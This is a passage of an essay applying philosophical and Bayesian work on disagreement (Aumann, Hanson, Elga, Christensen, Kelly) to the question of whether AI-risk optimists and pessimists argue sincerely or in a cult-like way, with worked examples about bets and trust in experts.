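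The argument from early statements is weaker for LeCun than for Amodei. Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* that in 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting with several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm. LeCun has been consistent for more than a decade, but in 2014 he already worked for a company that wanted the public to be calm. That is only a reason for suspicion, because a researcher who thought the danger was nonsense would have gone to the same meeting.

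### Does AI safety behave like a cult?

The people who worry about AI are closely connected. Holden Karnofsky wrote some of the best-known essays on AI risk, which the optimists in the 2023 project had to read. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a leading funder in the field, and helped run it until 2023. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, a leading AI company, to work on AI safety strategy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

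These connections could distort people's judgment without anyone being dishonest. A young researcher whose grant, job and friends all come from people who expect a catastrophe has a lot to lose by deciding that those people are wrong, and she may never notice that she is avoiding the question. Some members of the movement worry about this themselves. In a comment on Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, an effective altruist regrets the movement's "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". Another commenter there says that the AI safety community created the race to build AGI.

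Such remarks also count against the cult charge, because people in a cult don't usually criticize it on its own forums. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, was harsher. He complained on X that effective altruists in AI tend to be strategic about "how you spin the things you say" when they should just report what they think. Because he is a fellow pessimist, his doubts about their sincerity are among the more damaging testimony against them. Alexander publicly disagreed with him. Another member has complained that hardly any of the field's founders could get money from Open Philanthropy today, naming Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among others. If that is right, Open Philanthropy doesn't simply reward loyalty to the founders, though it could still reward agreement with its own views.

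Critics of the movement disagree about whether it has a doctrine. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or unifying text. They have an interest in the answer because they work for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. If they are right, the pessimists' case is harder to refute, but the community also looks less like a cult, since cults normally have a creed. A reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* similarly objected that there is no single "doomer" movement to criticize.

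The charge that the stories are unfalsifiable has some force. Nobody would survive to confirm a prediction of extinction, and a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong. One reply to Barnett and colleagues was that Yudkowsky had already answered the demand for purely empirical evidence in his early essays. That may be right, but quoting the founder is unlikely to convince outsiders that pessimists think independently. The pessimists in the 2023 project gave a better answer by naming events that would lower their estimates. Six of them had lowered theirs by the end, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing could change their minds.

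Some of the optimists' circles would fail the same test more easily. Andreessen and Sacks belong to a group that eNCA describes as personally and philosophically aligned with the investor Peter Thiel. Andreessen's firm, Leading the Future and the White House all joined in the attacks that Johnston collected, and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's declaration that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". An employee of one of these organizations who came to believe that AI might kill everyone would have as much to lose as a safety researcher who stopped believing it.

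Superforecasters don't have the same money at stake, but they are also a selected group with a shared method, and in 2023 they said that the opinions of other superforecasters would do most to change their minds. Economists, heart surgeons and most other small professions are selected groups too, whose members train together and review each other's grant applications. Such ties are so common among experts that finding them in one camp is weak evidence of cult thinking. Comparing what happens to dissenters in different fields would be more informative. If safety researchers who announce that they have become optimists lose their funding more often than, say, climate scientists who revise their estimates of warming, that would be solid evidence for the charge.

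### Bets on the end of the world

Tyler Cowen, who wrote *Are Disagreements Honest?* with Hanson, has suggested a more direct test of sincerity. He has asked people who expect a catastrophe whether they are trading on it, for example by shorting the stock market (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). Someone who would lose money by being wrong has a reason to think carefully and say what she believes.

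The usual answer is that nobody could collect on a bet on extinction. A contract that pays $1 million the day after everyone dies is worthless to any buyer, so its price would be zero whether people thought the risk was 0.1% or 50%. Short selling avoids this problem only if investors become alarmed well before the catastrophe. A pessimist who expects AI to keep making companies richer until it suddenly kills everyone would expect to lose money on a short position right up to the end.

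A pessimist could also be right about AI and still go broke betting against it. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so anyone who had shorted its shares because AI was dangerous would have been ruined. A pessimist who expected rapid progress should have bought the shares, but then people would have accused her of promoting her own investments.

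| Position | When it pays | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that pays after extinction | Never, for practical purposes | Nothing |
| Short position in shares | If investors panic before a catastrophe | A belief that others will see the danger in time |
| Shares in AI companies | If AI succeeds and people survive to sell | A belief in fast progress |
| Money now, repaid only if humanity survives | At once | A high estimate of near-term risk |

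Yudkowsky made a bet of the last kind with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. If each man values money 2% less for every year of waiting, the $200 is worth about $154 in 2017 money. Yudkowsky then expects to gain if he puts the chance of extinction by 2030 above 35%, and Caplan expects to gain if he puts it lower.

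A hundred dollars is too little to prove anything about a famous author. Larger bets of this kind require the lender to trust the pessimist to save enough to repay him, although she doesn't expect to be alive when the debt is due. An optimist who considers pessimists dishonest will not lend to them, so only optimists who already trust the pessimist will make such bets, and they have the least need for evidence of her honesty.

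The test is also weak for people with moderate estimates. If Hinton's 15% is spread evenly over 20 years, the risk is about 0.8% a year. Someone who believed that would have reason to save slightly less for old age, but the effect could easily be too small to distinguish from their other reasons for saving or spending. At 80% over ten years, the risk is about 15% a year, and someone who believed that would need a good reason to keep putting the usual amount into a pension. So financial behavior might show that someone with an extreme estimate is insincere, but it isn't much help in judging most pessimists.

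Existing investments are no easier to interpret. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher called Ho told Fortune (2026) that he was stressed about his OpenAI equity. He thought it was overvalued but couldn't sell it, and it made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. An outsider who knew only that he owned the shares would have concluded that he thought they were a good investment.

Prediction markets can avoid the payment problem by covering only futures in which people survive. In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet play money on why things went well. Its description cautions that having many possible reasons to choose from doesn't make a good outcome any likelier. Because the bets are conditional on a good outcome, the prices show which reasons traders find plausible but don't measure how likely that outcome is.

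### What a sacrifice can prove

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that Kokotajlo means what he says. Learning that he risked $2 million should raise that to 91% if a sincere person in his position is ten times as likely as an insincere one to take that risk. Early statements such as Amodei's are similar evidence of sincerity, because in 2013 he had no company to promote.

The same evidence does little to rebut the charge of cult thinking. People have given up careers, savings and even their lives for groups that had taught them false things. If people who believe in catastrophe because their friends do are as likely to make such sacrifices as people who reached the belief by careful study, we can't use the sacrifices to tell them apart. The 62-page debate from 2013 suggests that Amodei's fears didn't come from his business interests, but it also shows him talking with Yudkowsky,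 a central figure in the circle that critics call a cult.

How much a proof of sincerity should change a listener's mind depends on what he doubted. In the earlier example, Bob thought there was a 50% chance that Ann was honest in the broad sense, meaning that her words reflected her evidence, and his credence ended at 0.40. Suppose the other 50% was a 10% chance that she was lying and a 40% chance that she was fooling herself. If she proves that she isn't lying, the chance that her words reflect her evidence rises to 56%, and his credence rises only to 0.41. If lying had been his only worry, his credence would have risen to 0.50.

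Proof of dishonesty would be just as limited. If leaked emails showed that Amodei had made up his fears to sell Claude, people should stop counting his opinion as evidence. But Hinton's reasons for worry and the superforecasters' reasons for calm would be as good as before.

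## Whether distrust gives either side a reason to stand firm

Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people who doubt each other's honesty or judgment. An optimist who thinks the pessimists are a cult can accept the theorem and still disagree with them, and so can a pessimist who thinks the optimists are protecting their shares. Their distrust removes one reason to change their minds, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to think they are right. Whether an opponent is biased is also a factual question, and the two sides disagree about the answer.

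### Who is more biased?

Cowen and Hanson imagine two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away and get different impressions of its make and age. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, she can reasonably give her own impression more weight. But then John should give hers more weight too, and they will still agree about the car. If they don't know who sees better, they can pool their information about that as well, for example by asking who wears glasses. A lasting disagreement about their eyesight would be as hard to explain as one about the car.

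The same goes for bias. If the optimists' judgment were less distorted, honest pessimists who learned this would defer to them. In practice each side thinks the other is more biased, and they can disagree more about this than about catastrophe. An optimist who keeps his estimate of catastrophe at 0.12% while pessimists who trust him keep theirs at 20% must be at least 99.4% sure that the pessimists' estimates carry no information about the truth. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of that at 20%. The two are then 79 percentage points apart on whether pessimists are reliable, compared with 20 points on catastrophe, so explaining the gap over reliability takes even more distrust.

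A single suspicion could cover both questions, since someone who thinks a group is a cult won't believes its members when they deny it. That stops the regress, but the suspicion must still come from somewhere. If it comes from evidence, such as hidden payments or a string of failed predictions, the accuser can share that evidence, and it should sway honest people in both camps. Otherwise, he started out believing that his side reasons better.

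### Self-favoring priors

Cowen and Hanson think that most lasting disagreements depend on beliefs of that kind. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. If "average" means the median, at least 44% of the professors were wrong. In another survey, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People also overrate the groups they belong to, which matters more in a dispute between two camps.

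Suppose John believes, without evidence, that he reasons better than Mary. If he knows that people generally flatter themselves, he will admit that, had he been Mary, he would have thought Mary reasoned better. But his chance of being right depends on things like experience, education and intelligence. Once those are known, it makes no difference which of the two he is. Cowen and Hanson call this principle indexical independence, and a self-favoring prior violates it.

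They argue that people who rely on such priors fail by their own standards, because they condemn the same priors in others, for instance in a school administrator who favors his own son for an award. They don't try to settle whether the priors are irrational. An optimist who says that a pessimist's friends have shaped her beliefs is applying a reasonable standard, but he fails to apply it to himself if he assumes, without checking, that his employer or fellow forecasters haven't shaped his.

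People who think they reason better sometimes have evidence for it, such as superforecasters' scored records. But neither camp is ahead overall on the questions from the 2022 tournament that have resolved so far, so neither has much evidence of this kind on AI risk.

Cowen and Hanson suggest disagreeing only with people who show more signs of self-deception than you do. The signs include self-interest, emotional arousal, being unable to give supporting arguments and being unwilling to consider opposing ones. They warn that people who deceive themselves will pick whichever signs favor them. In the AI debate, optimists would probably point to pessimists' emotional arousal, and pessimists to optimists' self-interest.

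They also estimate how many people are "meta-rational", meaning honest truth-seekers who understand the theory of disagreement and don't favor themselves. Two such people should be able to recognize each other in a long conversation, and should then stop disagreeing about facts on which self-flattery could sway them. If one in 10,000 of the world's two million academics were meta-rational, and each academic had a thousand long conversations with random colleagues, there should be about ten pairs who no longer disagree. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, except perhaps in "cult-like or fan-like relationships". The calculation is crude, and such pairs might exist without anyone noticing. Still, it gives anyone a reason to hesitate before deciding that she is the honest one.

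### Where a prior came from

In standard models of belief, everybody always knows everybody's prior, so nobody can wonder how the priors arose. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds an earlier stage at which people can. A pre-prior is the credence a person would hold before learning which priors she and everyone else had received. Hanson then requires the two to fit together:

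pre-prior credence in an event, given everyone's priors = own prior credence in the event

He calls this condition pre-rationality. Someone who meets it has the same prior she would reach by learning which priors nature gave her and other people.

Hanson uses the example of a gene for optimism or pessimism. Suppose a sister and brother inherit different versions at random, and hers gives her a prior of 20% for an AI catastrophe while his gives him 0.1%. If she is pre-rational, learning who got which gene should lead her to 20%. If the genes had been swapped, it should have led her to 0.1%. So she must believe that catastrophe is 200 times less likely if the genes were swapped. But which sibling got which gene has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. If she accepts this, the two figures have to be equal, and she can't keep her 20% merely because she was born with it.

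Hanson applies the same reasoning to culture. Children copy the adults around them, and standard theories give little reason to think that some children are much better than others at copying the true beliefs. One person may have become a pessimist because a college friend lent her an essay, and another an optimist because his first job taught him to distrust dramatic forecasts. Each should ask whether they would have started with a different view if the truth about AI had been different. If the optimist's method has worked on hundreds of other questions, that record is information he can share with the pessimist, and it doesn't justify a difference in priors.

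A commenter on the post *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* objected that if he had been born in the Dark Ages, his beliefs would have been far less rational, but that other self would have been mistaken. Hanson replied that people who reasonably expect they would hold crazy beliefs if a crazy person had programmed them don't meet his condition. His claim was about people who aren't crazy and who commonly believe this of one another.

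That limits how far the argument applies to the AI debate, because many of the accusers do think the other side's reasoning went badly wrong. But they still have to justify that judgment. For example, an optimist who dismisses the pessimists' starting point as a product of their social circle has to explain what was better about the process that produced his own.

### When an opponent counts as a peer

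Philosophers have asked how much weight an opponent's opinion deserves. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines a peer as someone you consider as likely as you to be right if the two of you turn out to disagree. He argues you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own.

Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. You start out thinking you are equally good judges. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that you had been right about 70 times and were clearly the better judge. Elga considers it absurd to reach that conclusion just by comparing your opinions with hers. A pessimist makes this mistake if she treats every new article by an optimist as further proof that optimists can't reason, and so does an optimist who treats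 each new warning as further proof that pessimists can't.

Elga's equal weight rule often lets people keep their views when they disagree, because they often don't regard their opponents as peers. He describes two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls and what part rights play in ethics, so each expects the other to get abortion wrong. If one of them sets all those questions aside, she may have no definite opinion about how reliable her friend is, and then the rule doesn't require her to change her mind.

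Both AI camps can use this defense. They disagree about how far to trust long theoretical arguments and whether history is a good guide to new technology, so each has reasons to expect the other to be wrong about extinction. But the participants in the 2023 project also agreed on a good deal, including how likely AI was to outperform people at nearly all mental work this century. Elga says people who agree on that much may well have to regard each other as peers, or nearly so, on the questions where they still disagree.

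The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of peer, which helps explain how people can praise their opponents and still ignore them. A likelihood peer is someone you expect to be as accurate as you on a question. A conditional peer is someone you would consider as likely as you to be right if you learned that you disagreed. You might consider a well-informed friend your likelihood peer on whether the climate is warming, and still be 95% sure that she would be wrong if she denied it. Similarly, an optimist may sincerely call Hinton a brilliant scientist and consider him a likelihood peer, but not a conditional peer.

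### Dismissing an opponent fairly

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen proposes a rule, which he calls Independence, about which reasons for distrust count. Under this rule, when you judge how much weight to give an opponent's belief, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own belief about the disputed question.

In *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, Christensen gives an example in which distrust passes the test. At a music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, but then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because you know that parents overrate their children, and you would know this whoever had played better. The same test applies to the common accusations in the AI debate.

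| Reason for discounting an opponent | Does it depend on the disputed question? |
|---|---|
| She thinks AI could kill everyone, so she must be in a cult | Yes |
| He thinks AI is safe, so someone must be paying him | Yes |
| Her job and friendships depend on people who expect a catastrophe | No |
| He owns shares that new rules would make less valuable | No |

The last two reasons satisfy Independence, but anyone who uses them has to apply them to allies as well. Many pessimists at AI companies own shares, and an optimist's job and friendships can depend on other optimists. In the introduction to their 2010 collection *Disagreement*, Feldman and Warfield summarize a related difficulty that the philosopher Richard Fumerton found in his own view. Fumerton thinks you can discount your peers' opinions on the ground that philosophers in general are unreliable about the question, but he admits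 that this makes you unreliable too. An optimist who says that everyone who studies AI risk has something to gain faces the same problem if he has studied it himself.

When you can't judge an opponent's reliability, Christensen suggests moving towards their view only as far as you have good independent reason to think that they are sincere, well informed and likely to have reasoned correctly. Christensen considers a stranger in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone except him is deluded. If you had to move towards anyone you couldn't show, on neutral grounds, to be less reliable than you, this stranger could talk you into doubting almost everything.

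Under that rule, an optimist should give little weight to the views of an anonymous pessimist on social media. He should give more weight to Hinton's and Bengio's, because their prize is strong evidence of their competence in the field, whatever he thinks about extinction. A pessimist should give more weight to LeCun's views for the same reason. The prize is weaker evidence that any of the three can judge the risk of extinction.

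Knowing that you are honest can help in a dispute with one person, but it doesn't help much in a dispute between groups. If you and a friend disagree about which street a familiar restaurant is on, you can rule out that you are joking or drunk, but not that she is. Suppose instead that ten professors believe a claim, ten others deny it, and you are one of the believers. You can vouch only for yourself, so to explain the dispute by insincerity, you would have to suppose that all ten of your opponents are insincere and none of your nine allies are. An Anthropic researcher who knows that her own fear of AI is real is in much the same position.

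Repeated disagreement can justify distrust, but only under special conditions. Christensen imagines a world in which 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the remaining 1% are right only 1% of the time. You have good reason to be sure that yours is one of the reliable ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one yes-or-no question, the chance that yours is right falls to about 60%. If the two contradict each other on 17 unrelated questions, the stranger's almanac is almost certainly unreliable, and you can go back to trusting yours.

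Optimists and pessimists also disagree about many things, but their disagreements are closely connected. Two people who disagree about whether AI systems will seek power will disagree about a dozen other questions for that reason alone. Their tenth disagreement therefore adds much less evidence than a tenth disagreement between almanacs would. They also have no neutral reason to trust one side over the other, as someone comparing the almanacs does.

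Philosophers still disagree about how to state Independence. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* discusses a counterexample by Andrew Moon that has a close parallel in the AI debate. Suppose a source whom a pessimist knows to be reliable tells her that AI is dangerous, and also that if it is, the companies building it will deny this. A company whose record she doesn't know then denies it. Christensen's answer to Moon's case implies that she can dismiss the denial because the source has a good record, even though her reason for doing so seems to assume that AI is dangerous. An optimist could use the same defense if a reliable source had told him that AI is safe and that companies seeking regulation would say otherwise. In both cases, the source's record has to be on questions that people can check.

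### Whoever read the evidence correctly

Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose two peers study evidence that supports a credence of 0.2. One reads it correctly and says 0.2, and the other misreads it and says 0.8. If they weigh both opinions equally and move to 0.5, the original evidence no longer makes any difference, and the peer who read it correctly has to move as far as the one who misread it.

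But Kelly thinks that even people who are right should take disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who has correctly proved a famous conjecture, only for one colleague after another to mistakenly reject the proof. He thinks she should become less certain, because she knows she can make mistakes and their rejection is evidence that she has made one. Under what Kelly calls the Total Evidence View, what she should believe depends on both the proof and her colleagues' opinions.

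If Kelly is right, one AI camp may have better grounds for holding firm than the other, even if both are equally courteous and accomplished. But each camp believes that only it has read the evidence correctly. An optimist and a pessimist could both cite Kelly and keep their positions, and at least one of them would be misapplying his view.

Christensen replies that conciliation doesn't make the original evidence irrelevant. Meeting halfway is the right response to a peer's disagreement, but that disagreement is only one piece of evidence, and a person who misread the rest can still end up with an unjustified belief. He also thinks an outsider should weigh the two opinions differently than their holders should. If she has studied the evidence and concluded that it supports a probability of 0.2, and then hears one expert say 0.2 and another say 0.8, she should end up below 0.5, because the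 first expert confirms her own reading. People who follow the AI debate without belonging to either camp are often in her position, if they have studied the arguments for themselves.

*More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that a conciliatory view probably follows if evidence of your own fallibility should change your opinion about the original question at all, which it says is unsettled. Few people who accuse their opponents of bias could reject that condition, since they want evidence of bias to make those opponents less confident.

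### What distrust does to learning

Distrust also affects what people learn from new evidence. Suppose a research group publishes an alarming report about AI. An honest group would publish such a report with probability 0.5 if AI is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't, while a dishonest group would publish one either way. A pessimist thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous and is 90% sure that the group is honest. By Bayes' rule, the report should raise the pessimist's estimate of the danger to about 42%. An optimist who starts at 1% and is only 30% sure that the group is honest should move to about 1.2%. The starting figures are invented.

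The pessimist puts the probability of seeing the report at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55 if AI is dangerous and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 if it isn't. The optimist puts it at 0.85 and 0.73. He thinks an alarming report is almost as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, so he learns very little from it.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in danger before the report | 20% | 1% |
| Trust in the group before the report | 90% | 30% |
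| Credence after one alarming report | 42% | 1.2% |
| Trust after one alarming report | 62% | 4% |
| Credence after a second alarming report | 43% | 1.1% |
| Trust after a second alarming report | 34% | 0.5% |

One report widens the gap between them from 19 percentage points to about 41, and the ratio of their odds from 25 to about 62. If the optimist had trusted the group as much as the pessimist did, he would have moved to 2.8% and the ratio would have stayed at 25. Neither reasoned badly, given how much each trusted the group at the start.

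The alarming report makes the optimist's distrust look better supported, because he considered such a report unlikely from an honest group and certain from a dishonest one. But he thought it unlikely from an honest group partly because he believes AI is safe. Ordinary Bayesian updating requires him to use that belief when he judges the group, while Christensen's Independence principle requires him to set it aside because it is his view on the disputed question. People who think Bayes' rule is all there is to rational belief will see no reason to set it aside.

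A second warning from the same group slightly lowers the optimist's credence, and after ten in a row he is back at 1%. The pessimist is also back at about 20%, because an honest group would warn only half the time even in a dangerous world, so a group that always warns looks dishonest to her too.

The example also works in reverse. Suppose an industry laboratory publishes a reassuring report. An honest laboratory would do so with probability 0.5 if AI is safe and 0.1 if it is dangerous, while a dishonest one would do so in either case. If the optimist thinks there is a 90% chance that the laboratory is honest and the pessimist thinks there is a 30% chance, his estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous falls from 1% to about 0.35%, while hers falls only from 20% to about 18%.

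### Three models of lasting distrust

In *Scientific Polarization* (2018), Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall simulated a community of scientists who choose between a familiar action that succeeds half the time and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Those who favor the new action try it and share their results with everyone. Each scientist gives less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs are further from her own, and beyond a certain distance she ignores them.

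Some of these communities split permanently. One group becomes nearly certain that the new action is better, while the others stop listening and don't test it themselves. This happens even though all the data are genuine and everybody is trying to find the truth. As distrust grows more sensitive to differences of opinion, splits become more common and fewer scientists reach the right answer.

In their model, distrust depends only on how far apart people's opinions are. Optimists at 0.1% and pessimists at 20% are 0.199 apart, so they would ignore each other completely only if trust fell about five times as fast as distance grew. The model also assumes a steady supply of experimental results, but researchers can't run repeated experiments on human extinction. It probably best fits the narrower dispute over how AI systems behave in tests.

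In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz study two Bayesians who see the same endless series of signals. The two eventually agree if both know how often each signal would appear in a safe world and in a dangerous one, but they may never agree if they are unsure about those frequencies. Their disagreement can remain large even when their uncertainty is tiny. This can happen if they give a fairly high probability to frequencies far from those they expect, as under a Pareto distribution, but not if that probability falls off as quickly as it does in a normal distribution.

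Suppose a source sounds the alarm 30% of the time over many years, when people had expected 50% in a dangerous world and 10% in a safe one. The pessimist thinks the source is four times as likely to play down a real danger as to exaggerate a false one, and the optimist thinks the reverse. Her odds of danger therefore go up by a factor of four, which raises her probability from 20% to 50%, and his go down by the same factor, which lowers his from 1% to about 0.25%. More reports at the same rate would not change either estimate, so they would need some other way of finding out how the source works.

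Ing-Haw Cheng and Alice Hsiaw's *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement* (2022) assumes that people who are unsure about both a question and an expert's credibility mistakenly count what she says twice. They first use her statement to judge her credibility, then use that new judgment to decide how much weight to give the same statement. In the example above, an optimist who did this would read the alarming report with his reduced trust of 4% instead of the original 30%, and would end at 1.02% instead of 1.16%.

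Cheng and Hsiaw show that this error makes first impressions last. People who start with the same beliefs and hear the same experts can end up disagreeing about both the question and the experts, just because they heard the experts in a different order. A student who reads Yudkowsky before LeCun might come to distrust LeCun, while her roommate, who reads LeCun first, might come to distrust Yudkowsky. If both used Bayesian updating correctly, they would reach the same view. The model therefore gives people in both camps a reason to doubt their own distrust, particularly if it dates from the first things they read about AI.

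The research group in the example could win the optimist's trust by publishing a reassuring report, which a dishonest group would never do. An honest one would do so half the time if AI is dangerous and nine times in ten if it isn't. If the group follows its first warning with a reassuring report, the optimist becomes certain that it is honest, and his credence in danger rises from 1.2% to 2.7% because he now takes the earlier warning seriously. The effect is weaker if dishonest groups sometimes publish reassuring reports to gain trust. If they would do so one time in ten, his credence rises only to about 1.5%, and his trust only recovers to about 30%, where it started.
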